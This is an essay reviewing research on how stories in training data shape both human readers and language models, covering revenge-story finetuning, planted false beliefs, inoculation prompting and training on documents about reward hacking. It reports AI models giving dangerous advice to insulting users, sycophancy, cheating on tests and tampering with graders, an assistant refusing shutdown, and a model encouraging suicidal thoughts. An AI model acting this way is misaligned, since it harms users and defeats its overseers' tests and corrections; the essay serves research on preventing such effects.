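In tests, another model played a user who wanted advice on subjects that did not appear in the stories, such as insulin doses, mortgages and computer code. After training that included 100 stories of revenge (1.7% of the total), the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a user who insulted it and in none with a user who stayed polite. A model trained only on the polite stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

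Some of that 16% may reflect sycophancy rather than revenge. A user who swears at good advice seems to be rejecting it, and a chatbot might take the advice back to please them. The team therefore ran a stricter test, in which the user insulted the chatbot's dull writing and then asked an unrelated question, such as whether to stir honey, which can give infants botulism, or banana into a baby's oatmeal. The version of GPT-4.1 trained on 100 revenge stories almost never recommended the dangerous option, while the version trained on 2,000 did so between 8% and 64% of the time, depending on the question.

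The script clearly transferred, but it is less certain that 100 stories are enough to transfer it. The evidence that they are is slightly better for Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model. After training on 100 revenge stories, it recommended the dangerous option in 3% to 22% of cases. But on one of the four questions, a version trained only on polite stories also recommended the dangerous option 13% of the time after an insult.

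### Preferences shown only through body language

The second experiment is the closest existing test of whether a model can learn a relational preference from fiction. A language model wrote dialogues in which one person helps another, either with a spreadsheet or through a difficult time such as losing a job or a pet. The helper is always competent and never expresses an opinion about the task.

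In one set of 4,000 stories, the narration uses body language to suggest that the helpers like spreadsheets and dislike comforting people. One woman puts her hands on the keyboard while she is still looking at the colleague who is asking for help. Helpers who dislike a task tense up briefly or keep the materials at a distance. A second set of stories reverses the two preferences, and a third describes the scene without suggesting any preference. Two other models checked the narration, and the team discarded every story in which either model found the preference named, even as indirectly as "unwanted labor".

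The team finetuned Kimi-K2.6 on each set, with four training runs per set. They then asked the model which of two tasks it would prefer, pairing each of 20 spreadsheet tasks with each of 20 emotional-support tasks, in both orders. They also asked it to choose between two kinds of task that the stories had not covered. The table gives the average probability of choosing the first kind.

| Training | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic puzzles over comfort media |
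|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral stories | 43% | 36% |
| Helpers like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helpers like emotional support | 16% | 32% |

Comfort media means requests such as finding a romance novel to suit someone's mood. A preference for spreadsheets evidently became a broader preference for analytical work. The opposite preference spread less. Stories about helpers who liked comforting people made the model choose logic puzzles only 4 points less often than neutral stories did. The models trained on opposite preferences also differed in the expected direction on two other pairs of tasks. For example, the model trained on stories about spreadsheet lovers chose tabletop strategy games over heartfelt writing 41% of the time, compared with 24% for the other model.

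GPT-4.1 gave similar results in only one direction. Stories about characters who loved spreadsheets raised its choice of spreadsheets from 24% to 67%. Stories with the opposite preference lowered it to 19%, but neutral stories also lowered it substantially, so the drop is not evidence of a learned preference. The effect also extends beyond relationships. When the team replaced the two tasks with Latin and botany, Kimi-K2.6 chose Latin 81% of the time after stories about helpers who liked it and 22% after stories about those who did not.

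No character in these stories chooses between tasks or says which they prefer, so the model cannot have copied its answers from the text. But it may not have learned them from the helper either. If spreadsheets appear alongside pleasant descriptions in thousands of stories, the model could learn to associate the two without attributing the pleasure to anyone. Stories in which the person asking for help shows enjoyment and the helper seems indifferent would distinguish between these explanations.

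Choosing to comfort someone rather than fix their spreadsheet is close to a relational goal, but the test measures only a stated choice. A model that chooses the spreadsheet might still comfort a grieving user as well as before, as the helpers in the stories do, or it might keep steering the conversation back to practical tasks such as the funeral budget.

Romantic fiction relies heavily on body language to show what characters want. For example, a heroine may tell a man he should go while keeping her hand on his sleeve. If a model can learn preferences from body language, it might learn from such a scene to want a visitor to stay, even if every spoken line is a considerate goodbye. A developer who screened only the dialogue would miss this.

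### Which characters have the most influence

To compare characters, the Truthful AI team put two kinds of story into the same training set, 4,000 of each. In one, a friendly and knowledgeable helper starts talking about bees after being told not to do something. In the other, a rival character starts talking about crows after the same instruction. The team then repeated the training with the animals swapped, in case one animal was easier to learn.

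When the rival was dismissive and trying to leave the conversation, the Assistant adopted the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The team calls this the affinity effect, meaning a persona takes on more from characters who resemble it. The helpful character also had more influence than sarcastic helpers, saboteurs and peers. The gap was smallest, about 30% to 20%, when the rival was a polite person asking for help.

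The team then instructed the same finetuned models to be dismissive, without further training, and the models switched to the dismissive characters' animal. They had learned both quirks and produced the one that matched the persona they were enacting, so it is unlikely that helpful characters are just easier to learn from. The switch was clear for dismissive and sarcastic personas and weaker for saboteurs and peers.

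In another set of stories, the rival was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. In general, the more of these habits the team asked the Assistant to adopt, the more often it also produced the rival's quirk.

The affinity effect does not depend on post-training. The team finetuned a base model, which has no Assistant persona, on the stories as plain documents, then prompted it with example dialogues to play different characters. The model took after the stories' helpful characters when it played a helpful AI, and after dismissive and sarcastic ones when it played Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television.

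This version most closely resembles how models are trained on novels in pretraining. Dilution also had its largest effect here, as mixing the stories with pretraining-like text made the transfer substantially weaker. Some simple quirks still transferred when the team mixed stories with ordinary chat data. A real corpus dilutes any one kind of character far more than these experiments did, although it may also contain many more examples of that kind.

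### The same stories with different universities

Helpful and dismissive characters differ in tone, vocabulary and much else, so it is hard to tell which differences matter. The team avoided this problem by writing stories in which a university is named on a mug, sweatshirt or diploma but plays no part in the conversation. They left the name blank, then filled it in with elite universities such as Yale and Cambridge or less prestigious ones such as Wichita State.

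GPT-4.1 nevertheless adopted the quirk of helpers from elite universities in 49.6% of conversations and that of the other helpers in 21.7%. It also took on the opinions of characters from elite universities. When those characters argued for prioritising future generations and the others argued for people alive today, 54.8% of the model's answers favoured future generations. The figure was 27.5% when the team assigned the universities at random and 21.1% when it swapped them between the two groups.

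Elite universities had the advantage in all six variations, which used different animals and amounts of narration, but the size of that advantage ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. In Kimi-K2.6, the gap nearly disappeared when each training step changed the model more.

The Assistant may resemble graduates of elite universities because it is an expert on so many subjects. Or the model may give more weight to prestigious people, which in humans would look more like wishful identification than similarity. Earlier work found that a source's credibility had little effect on whether models believed it, but those experiments did not put rival sources in the same training set. Either way, a developer who checked only whether a story's characters were kind and helpful could miss a trait that strongly affects their influence.

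### Why copying words is not enough

A model could learn that "crow" tends to follow "don't" without representing any character. Such word associations cannot explain the affinity effect, because both animals follow the same kind of prohibition equally often in training. If the model had learned only these associations, changing its personality should not change the animal. The revenge experiment also used different wording and subjects in training and testing.

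These results are hard to explain with Anthropic's persona selection model, in which training on a reply shifts the Assistant towards the characters most likely to give it. Here the reply is a story that a user asked for, and a caring professional and a jealous lover could both write a story about somebody else who talks about bees. Training on the story should therefore do little to shift the Assistant towards one rather than the other. The bee habit is also too arbitrary to belong to any character likely to appear in the pretraining data.

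The Truthful AI team suggests that the model matches patterns in its internal state rather than in words. In training, the model learns that its state just after a character in a story hears the prohibition leads to bees. If a user says something similar in a chat and the model's state is similar enough, that state leads to bees too. The character's earlier conduct is part of the state, which is why a helpful character has more influence on a helpful Assistant.

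A defender of the persona selection model could reply that the stories change what the language model predicts about helpful people in general, not which character the Assistant is. The Assistant would then change because it belongs to that group. On this account, stories could affect both which character the language model selects and what that character is like.

### Human characters and AI characters

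Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found an early hint that human characters can influence the Assistant. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, they used a statistical method to estimate how a model's answers would change if developers added a particular passage to its training text. Turner cited their analysis of an early Anthropic assistant's refusal to be shut down.

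In the top passage for a model with 52 billion parameters, HAL 9000's crew is about to leave him behind. He says he is sorry that they cannot stay and asks them why. The second passage, about the man dying of thirst, shares few words with the assistant's reply, but both concern a wish to go on living. For a much smaller model, the top passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing".

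This method can suggest a link but does not establish that the desert story caused the refusal. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training text, and they analysed the pretrained model rather than the finetuned assistant that gave the reply. The method also estimates the effect of small changes to a finished model, so it can miss how a long training run shaped that model.

*Story Imprinting* provides the missing experiment by showing that stories about humans change the Assistant. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters had no significantly greater influence than those about humans. If that holds up, a character's conduct matters more than whether the character is human or an AI, and Anthropic's stories about admirable AIs might have worked about as well with admirable people.

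### Lovers and confidants

The third prediction fits models better than people. Helpful characters influence the Assistant more than dismissive ones do, and the difference is far larger than the effects researchers usually find when they match a story's hero to its readers. The part of the prediction about fictional AIs has no support so far.

A friend who advises a lover probably resembles the Assistant more than the lover does. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open-weight models answer questions while playing 275 roles, and compared the models' activations. The roles differed most along an axis with consultants, reviewers and tutors at one end and bards, tricksters and ghosts at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. In Google's Gemma 2, "romantic" was among the five roles furthest from that end, although the word could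 mean a dreamer as well as a lover. In Meta's Llama 3.3, the traits most like the Assistant's included patience and supportiveness, which suit a confidant.

Romance fiction may therefore influence a chatbot more through its confidants than through its lovers. A heroine's best friend answers the phone at midnight, listens and gives advice. In many plots, she tells the heroine to go after the man she loves. A model that took after such friends might encourage a user to keep pursuing someone who had said no, advice based on the belief that love conquers every obstacle, but it would not court users itself. This is a guess, because the affinity experiments used technical helpers and not characters from romances. Fictional lovers can also be patient and supportive, so the two groups overlap.

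The lovers' script could still matter in some conversations. Lu and colleagues found that emotional disclosures from users tended to move models away from the Assistant end of the scale. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. The persona experiments suggest that a model can learn a rival character's habit and show it only when playing a similar character. A chatbot might then say goodnight normally to most users but plead with a lonely one to stay, or plead with any user when an app instructs it to play a devoted partner.

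The rival-pair method could test both possibilities. In half the stories, a lover would learn that the other person has to leave, and in the other half, a confidant would learn this. The lover and the confidant would respond with different harmless quirks, and the researchers would swap the quirks in a second training run. They would then check which quirk the Assistant produced when a user said goodnight, both after an hour of help with a spreadsheet and after an hour of talking about a divorce.

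## Absorption in a story and knowing that it is fiction

Making a character resemble the reader does little to make a story more persuasive, but the reader's absorption seems to matter more. Someone deep in a novel may stop hearing the traffic outside and stop questioning whether a sensible woman would take her former partner back. The fourth prediction was that absorption strengthens a story's effect, and that knowing the story is invented does little to reduce that effect.

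### How absorption could persuade

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". Richard Gerrig compared reading to a journey in which the traveller loses touch with parts of the real world and comes back slightly changed. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) made transportation measurable and defined it as a mental process in which attention, imagery and feeling all focus on the events of the story.

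Their questionnaire has 15 statements, which readers rate from 1 to 7, so scores run from 15 to 105. Eleven statements apply to any story, such as "The narrative affected me emotionally" and, scored in reverse, "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative". The other four are about how vividly the reader pictured particular characters or places.

Most research on persuasion had dealt with arguments. A careful reader of an editorial compares its claims with what they already know and rejects the weak ones. Green and Brock think a transported reader does much less of this, because stopping to object would interrupt the story. They also cite the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who proposed that people at first believe whatever they read and need effort to disbelieve it. A vivid story may also persuade by feeling like something the reader lived through, and readers who grow fond of a character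 may give more weight to that character's beliefs.

Romantic comedies are well suited to this kind of persuasion. When a film shows a rejected man who keeps trying until the woman gives in, it contains no explicit argument for persistence that viewers could dispute.

### A murder at the mall and a boy on the ice

Across three experiments, Green and Brock had 440 students read a true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. They then asked the students about things the story implied but never stated, such as how common stabbings are and whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out unsupervised. In the combined data, the more transported half of the readers gave answers significantly closer to the story on all four sets of beliefs. The differences were modest, with a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations in beliefs about violence in the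 largest experiment.

In the second experiment, 69 students also went back through the story and circled anything that seemed false. The more transported half circled about 4 things on average, and the other half between 10 and 11. People who generally enjoy thinking hard did not circle more than anyone else. These results fit the idea that absorption suppresses doubt, but the doubts may have come first, since it is hard to become absorbed in a story that seems implausible.

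To find out whether absorption causes persuasion, researchers have to vary how absorbed people are. Green and Brock tried this by asking some students to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader, but several reported that they had got caught up in the murder story and forgotten the task. So they chose a less gripping story for the fourth experiment, in which a boy and his dog are starving on an ice floe and neither attacks the other. Some students read it normally, others looked for difficult words, and a control group did not read it.

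On a seven-point scale of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, the normal readers averaged 4.86, the word hunters 4.65 and the control group 4.50. The word hunt reduced transportation by about 5 points, and the gap in beliefs between the normal readers and the word hunters was about a third of a standard deviation. An experiment like this is better evidence than a comparison of readers who happened to be more or less absorbed. However, the word hunters also remembered the story slightly less well, and the gap in beliefs was no longer statistically significant once Green and Brock adjusted for this difference in memory.

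### What the pooled results add

*The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) combined 132 effect sizes from 76 articles to see how closely transportation, or absorption in a story, is related to readers' responses. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) looked instead at the effect of exposure to a story. Both papers report correlations.

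| Outcome | Correlation with transportation | Correlation with exposure to a story |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in response to the story | .57 | not studied |
| Attitudes | .44 | .19 |
| Intentions | .31 | .17 |
| Beliefs | .26 | .17 |
| Critical thoughts | −.20 | not studied |
| Behaviour | too few studies | .23 |

As the theory predicts, readers who are more absorbed in a story tend to have fewer critical thoughts about it, but the correlation is weak, and absorbed readers still raise objections.

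Several things may inflate the figures for transportation. Someone who loved a story will probably report both that it absorbed them and that they agree with it. Van Laer and colleagues also corrected for imprecise questionnaires, which raises a correlation. For example, if a questionnaire has a reliability of .80, an observed correlation of .23 becomes .23/√.80, or about .26. The measure of transportation also mattered. Across all outcomes, studies using Green and Brock's scale averaged .34 and studies using other scales averaged .56, perhaps because many studies in the second group first asked cheerfully worded questions about feelings.

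The correlations with exposure are larger than the average of .107 in research on television viewing, but this does not mean that one story has more influence than years of television. Experimenters usually ask about the story's own subject while it is still fresh, whereas surveys of viewers cover a general belief that many programmes may have touched on. The figure for behaviour comes from only five studies with 978 people. Another meta-analysis, *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, covered 25 studies with 9,330 people and found an average of .063, with no significant effect for printed stories.

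### Condoms in romance novels

The experiment most relevant to relational scripts is *Love Means Never Having to Be Careful* (2000), by the psychologists Amanda Diekman, Mary McDonald and Wendi Gardner. It examined a script common in romance novels, in which passion sweeps the heroine away and nobody discusses contraception. Women who read more romances had more negative attitudes to condoms and were less likely to intend to use them.

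That survey has a self-selection problem, so Diekman and colleagues also had women read romantic stories with or without safe sex. Those who read the stories with safe sex had more positive attitudes to condoms afterwards. Their intentions to use condoms also rose, but this result was only marginally significant.

The experiment shows that changing one step of a sexual script can change what readers think of that step, at least briefly. It does not establish that ordinary romances caused the negative attitudes in the survey. A story that mentions condoms may just remind readers of health advice they already accept. Still, few studies of people have come so close to changing only the relational script in a story. The design would suit a model just as well. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same love stories, except that the lovers respect a refusal in one set and ignore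 it in the other.

### A warning from research on literary fiction

One of the best-known claims about the effects of reading a single story has not held up well. In 2013, the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported in *Science* that reading a few pages of literary fiction, but not popular fiction or non-fiction, made people better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes.

Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2016 with 792 people and found no advantage for literary fiction. Kidd and Castano blamed flaws in the replication's methods, but in 2018 a large replication project led by Colin Camerer could not reproduce the result either. David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir's meta-analysis of 14 experiments estimated that reading fiction improves social understanding by about 0.15 standard deviations. Panero and colleagues did find that people who had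 read more fiction over their lives scored higher, though this may be partly because people who are good at judging emotions enjoy novels more.

Green and Brock's experiments and Diekman's are open to the same doubts, because they were small and measured the effect of one sitting. But their claims are more modest, and it is easier to believe that a story about a stabbing makes stabbings seem more common than that a few pages by any good writer improve a general skill. If the same holds for models, researchers should expect a story about a clingy farewell to change how a model says goodbye before it changes how well the model understands people.

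### Whether readers discount fiction

Green and Brock also varied the source they gave readers for the stories. They presented the murder either as a newspaper report or as a short story from a fiction magazine, and in the third experiment some students read that it was a doctor's dream. These labels did not significantly affect transportation or, in the full samples, beliefs.

Many readers did not register the label. In the third experiment, 91 of about 270 students were wrong about whether the story was true, even though the label was at the top of every page. Among readers who answered correctly, the first two experiments gave conflicting results. In the first, readers of "fiction" thought violence was more common than readers of "news" did. In the second, readers of "news" held beliefs closer to the story on two of the four sets of beliefs.

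In the fourth experiment, students had to circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before reading, and nearly all later remembered correctly which they had circled. The label still had no significant effect on their beliefs. But with just over 80 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more, so it rules out a strong protective effect but not a weak one. Braddock and Dillard found mixed results when they compared fictional with factual stories across studies.

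Readers also pick up false facts from stories. Gerrig and Deborah Prentice showed in 1991 that people partly absorbed claims such as "mental illness is contagious" from a story they knew to be fiction. Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues later planted errors in short stories and found that readers repeated them in a general-knowledge quiz. Warning readers that the stories might contain errors did not help, but having them look for errors as they read did. Disputing false claims while reading seems to protect people better than knowing that the story is fiction.

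Another reason a label may not help with relationships is that it marks only the events as invented, while a script is a general expectation about how people behave. Knowing that Elizabeth Bennet never existed gives readers no reason to doubt that a proud man may turn out to be kind.

### What absorption could mean for a model

Absorption has no established counterpart in language models. A reader's mind can wander during a dull chapter, but training adjusts a model's weights on every passage, whether dull or gripping. A good story can also suppress a reader's objections, but a model does not form objections during training.

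A narrator's account of what a character thinks and feels may be a partial counterpart to absorption for a model. It gives human readers material for imagery and feeling, and it gives a model extra text that links a character's behaviour to reasons. Anthropic's stories about emotionally healthy AIs describe the AI's thoughts. In *Story Imprinting*, a model learned preferences that the narrator revealed only by describing body language. Neither experiment compared stories that told the same events with and without a character's thoughts and feelings, so these descriptions may not have contributed to the improvement in Anthropic's models.

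Research on false facts suggests that the qualities that draw people into a story have less effect on models than on people. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written documents per false claim, such as the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tested whether the model "believed" the claim, meaning whether it used the claim in other tasks, defended it when challenged and represented it internally much as it represents true statements.

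Making the documents more realistic helped the models much less than making them consistent with one another and stating the claim more directly. Van Laer and colleagues found that people were more absorbed by lifelike stories (a correlation of .27). When the documents covered more situations, the models were more likely to apply a claim to distantly related questions, but their answers to direct questions about it changed little.

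The trained models also raised surprisingly few objections to the false claims. When Slocum and colleagues told them that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense, their belief in it fell only slightly. When asked to find what was wrong with a text based on the false claim, they usually failed unless the claim was blatantly absurd, such as a new law of gravity. Transported readers also found fewer false notes, but for a different reason. They were too absorbed to check the story against what they knew, whereas training had changed the beliefs that the models would check a text against.

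### Labels on training documents

A developer may not be able to make romance novels harmless by marking them as fiction. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, tested such labels on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The training documents contained invented claims, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Strongly worded notices before and after each document labelled its contents as imaginary.

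After training on four sets of labelled documents, the model identified the claims as fictional in about 9% of its answers on average, compared with 15% without labels. This difference is small relative to the uncertainty. Slocum and colleagues first observed that such labels have little effect, and in 2026 Mayne and colleagues showed that the finding is robust and named it Negation Neglect. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues also found a similar result for behaviour, in which a model trained on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden misbehaved almost as often as one trained on the same examples without labels.

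The failure is specific to training. When the same kind of document and notice appear in a prompt, models readily identify the claims as false. They can also store the fact that something is fictional. Penman built a small network that edits the adjustments made during training, and models trained through it identified the claims as fictional about 91% of the time. Written labels alone apparently don't produce the adjustments needed for this.

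Slocum and colleagues also rewrote their documents to attribute the claims to famous people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody, and the model believed the claims equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat, but it changed much more of the text than changing the source did. Other work, which both papers cite, suggests that models learn to trust sources that have been reliable in training, so the effect of a source may depend on how much practice a model has had with that kind of source.

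That would also explain why more natural labels may work better. In an informal experiment reported in *gabeorosan's shortform* on LessWrong, stating flatly that the document was false had little effect, but attributing it to a well-known author of fiction significantly reduced the model's belief in it. A training corpus contains many novels under their authors' names and very few texts that begin by denying everything that follows. If this result holds up, a model may discount the facts in a famous novel more than those in an anonymous story on the web.

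Most of these experiments tested claims of fact, so they don't establish that a model that knows a novel is fiction would discount its relational scripts. The evidence on behaviour gives less reason to expect that it would. This evidence includes the examples labelled as forbidden and Anthropic's stories about admirable AIs, which were obviously fictional but still made blackmail less common.

Asserting a falsehood may have worse side effects on a model that still represents the truth. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares instructing a model to assert a falsehood with training it on documents that describe a world where the falsehood is true. Misalignment was greatest in models that asserted the falsehood while still representing the truth, and least in models where the falsehood had fully replaced the truth. By analogy, though nobody has tested this, training a chatbot to tell users that it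 missed them, when the model represents this as untrue, might have worse side effects than training it on a novel in which a lover says the same thing.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

One kind of framing, inoculation prompting, does protect models. A developer who has to train on flawed examples adds an instruction that asks for the flaw, then leaves it out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested this in four settings with small open-weight models (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025).

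In one experiment, every training example was code that passed the visible test by cheating. Wichers and colleagues added instructions that asked for this, for example by requesting code that would pass the test shown but break on almost anything else. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct solutions more often after this training than before it. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

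Two other settings are closer to relationships. In the first, a model learned to imitate Reddit replies chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five instructions tested during training, including one asking for "a very mean and disrespectful response", made the model less hostile in later use than adding a safety instruction when the model was used. The milder instructions helped less.

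In the second, the training examples praised users for correct answers to mathematics problems, which taught the model to agree with wrong answers too. Telling the model during training that the user was right mostly reduced this sycophancy. Telling it to praise the user reduced the praise but not the sycophancy. Small changes in wording also mattered, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". An instruction seems to protect mainly against the behaviour it names, so asking for affectionate replies during training might make a chatbot less gushing but no less reluctant to let users leave.

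### Why a request can work where a label fails

During training, a model assigns a probability *p* to the next token in the example. The update then pushes that token's score up with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*, so text that the model already expects changes it very little. The invented numbers below illustrate this for a word in a possessive reply.

| What comes before the reply | Probability of the word (*p*) | Pressure to change (1 − *p*) |
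|---|---|---|
| An ordinary message | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A request for a possessive reply | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A notice that the text is fiction | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| A warning that such replies are forbidden | 0.05 | 0.95 |

When a user requests possessiveness, the reply is predictable, so the model learns little from it. A notice that the text is fiction doesn't make the events of the story predictable, and a warning, if anything, makes the reply more surprising. The persona selection model also implies that a requested reply has little effect, because it is weak evidence about who the Assistant is.

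If this explanation is right, the instructions that bring out a behaviour most strongly before training should also protect against it best. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of .57 to .90 between these two effects in four of five cases. The fifth case doesn't fit the explanation, because none of the instructions made the coding model cheat before training, yet they still protected against cheating. Perhaps the model learned during training to connect cheating with the instruction, which would leave its ordinary behaviour unchanged.

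The same reasoning helps to explain the result in *Story Imprinting*. The users' requests made it predictable that the Assistant would write a story, but not that a character would keep talking about bees, and the Assistant picked up that habit. It should pick up the habit less if users ask for a story about someone who keeps mentioning bees.

This part of the fourth prediction therefore holds for models only with a qualification. Calling a text fiction gives little protection, but describing the behaviour in advance may give a lot. Fan fiction tags often describe how the characters will treat one another, and people who ask chatbots for stories often specify the plot, but a novel in a pretraining corpus may have only a title before the first chapter. It is unknown whether tags protect a model as instructions do.

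### Cues that bring the behaviour back

Inoculation can also leave the unwanted behaviour in place in some situations. In 2025, Tan and colleagues used the technique against emergent misalignment by pairing examples of insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. In an experiment reported in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), eight copies of GPT-4.1 were trained on such code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". These models misbehaved again under other system prompts (the background instructions a developer gives), including harmless ones.

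*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports results for a version of the technique that uses an invented word as the marker. With an ordinary prompt, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 on questions like those in its training and 0.17 on others. The scores rose to 0.51 and 0.37 when the prompt mentioned quarantine, which models gave as a synonym for the invented word, and to 0.43 and 0.33 when it mentioned a simulation.

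The cues for relational behaviour would often be part of the product. Suppose a developer trains a model on possessive replies that all follow a request to play a jealous partner. The model might still say goodnight politely to someone who has been working on a spreadsheet. But a companion app's standard instructions may describe a devoted boyfriend, and a lonely user may start flirting without asking for role-play. Both resemble the original request, so the model could give possessive replies to the users most likely to take them seriously.

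## What later experience and later training undo

Inoculation is meant to keep a model from learning a behaviour. More often, developers use later training to correct what a model has already learned. The fifth prediction was that direct experience weakens what people have learned from stories, and that post-training does the same for a model.

### What real relationships correct

Someone who expects a partner to guess their wishes will probably be disappointed a few times and may then stop expecting it. Because of this possibility, Segrin and Nabi surveyed only students who had never married. But cultivation theory does not clearly predict that experience will correct such expectations. Under Gerbner's idea of resonance, a whirlwind romance that goes well could strengthen a belief in love at first sight.

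In *Where Fantasy Meets Reality* (2009), the psychologists Bjarne Holmes and Kimberly Johnson used a survey and an experiment to test whether the link between romantic media and people's beliefs and standards differs between single and attached people. In an experiment that their laboratory at Heriot-Watt University described to the press, 100 students watched the romantic comedy *Serendipity* and another 100 watched a David Lynch drama. Students who watched *Serendipity* were more likely to believe in fate and destiny afterwards.

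Relationship status is a crude measure of experience, though. A single student who ended a four-year relationship last month may have more experience than an attached student who met their partner a week ago. Romantic beliefs may also affect who enters a relationship. So even a large difference between single and attached viewers would not show that relationships had corrected anyone's beliefs.

Television romance still seems to matter to married people, who have more relationship experience than most students. Jeremy Osborn surveyed 392 married people for *When TV and Marriage Meet* (2012) and found that those who believed more in television's portrayals of romance were less committed to their own marriages. But this was another one-time survey, and unhappy spouses may be more willing to believe that other couples have it better.

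A proper test would follow people from before their first serious relationship until well after it, and record what they watch and what they believe. Such studies are scarce, so the part of the fifth prediction about people rests more on common sense than on data. Time alone may not weaken the beliefs people take from fiction. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found in 2007 that false claims in a fictional story influenced readers more after two weeks than immediately after reading.

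### The case that post-training washes stories out

The strongest objection to a lasting effect of stories on models comes from AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about dangerous AI. Critics had told the group that these scenarios might help bring the danger about. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values compared with post-training. Claude 4 does not behave like the Terminator, and it appears to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which few fictional robots have. When Claude does something its developers did not intend, such as flattering users, the cause is more often the rewards used in post-training than the text used in pretraining.

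The group also expected training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, to grow from 1–10% of computing to half by 2026. Stories would then have even less influence if a stage's share of computing reflects its share of influence on values, which the group admits is an intuition.

The main evidence is an Anthropic experiment. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training a model on descriptions of it cheating makes it start to cheat. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one describing a Claude that always reward hacks when it can and one describing a Claude that never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no examples of it. The researchers then continued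 pretraining several models, each on one of the two sets.

The table gives the share of responses in which each model cheated, and the share in which it reasoned in its private notes about earning reward. Haiku is a small Claude model, and the other is the largest of a series that Anthropic trained for research.

| Extra documents | Haiku: cheating | Haiku: reasoning about reward | Largest model: cheating | Largest model: reasoning about reward |
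|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 0.1% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude never cheats | 2.9% | 0.3% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Claude always cheats | 7.2% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

Hu and colleagues next put the Haiku versions through several kinds of realistic post-training. This removed the increase in the two most serious behaviours, deceiving the user and tampering with the code that graded the answers, apart from a small rise in deceptive reasoning (from 0.1% to 1.5%) under one method. But tampering was very rare even before this post-training. The model trained on documents about cheating attempted it in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained without extra documents.

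Milder effects sometimes lasted, though AI Futures Project plays this down. Cheating on everyday tasks remained slightly more common after every kind of post-training, although some of these differences may be due to chance. The part of the experiment closest to relationships measured sycophancy by having users describe their politics and then ask for the model's opinion. Training the model to imitate the example replies used for Anthropic's products removed any significant effect of the documents on this test. After each of the other methods, at least one set of documents still made a difference.

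Some influence may also survive without being visible. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models that rarely reasoned about reward after post-training on tasks that rewarded cheating. All of them began to cheat more, but those that had earlier been trained on text about Claude cheating reasoned about reward much more often. By analogy, a possessive script could stay hidden in a well-behaved chatbot until a company started rewarding it for longer conversations.

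AI Futures Project argues that the experiment exaggerates the danger anyway, because the models were trained on the documents in a concentrated batch at the end of pretraining. Hu and colleagues agree that this made the claims artificially prominent. AI Futures Project adds that any one scenario it publishes is a tiny fraction of training text. This defends a single essay well, but it does not apply to a genre as large as romance.

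### Why a trained habit may spring back

One reply to the objection is that post-training itself may not last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are elastic, meaning that further finetuning tends to return them to what they learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a model as a program for compressing data, since a model that predicts text well can also store it compactly. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, and it gains most by fitting the largest dataset. If a small new dataset disturbs the model, the damage to its fit on each older dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

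*F* ∝ |*D*| × Δ*KL*

Here |*D*| is the size of a dataset and Δ*KL* is how much further the model's output moves away from it. The formula has the same form as Hooke's law for two springs joined end to end, where the same force *F* acts on both and the stiffer one stretches less. The pretraining data corresponds to the stiffer spring. Tice and colleagues trained their models on about 550 billion tokens of pretraining and midtraining data but only about 4 billion tokens of example conversations. On this theory, later training should disturb what the models learned from the conversations roughly 140 times as much as what they learned from the earlier data.

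Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. First, they saved three successive versions of a model during finetuning, then trained earlier versions on the replies of later ones and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' replies was easier in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny (a training loss of 0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

Second, they finetuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models with more positive training started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

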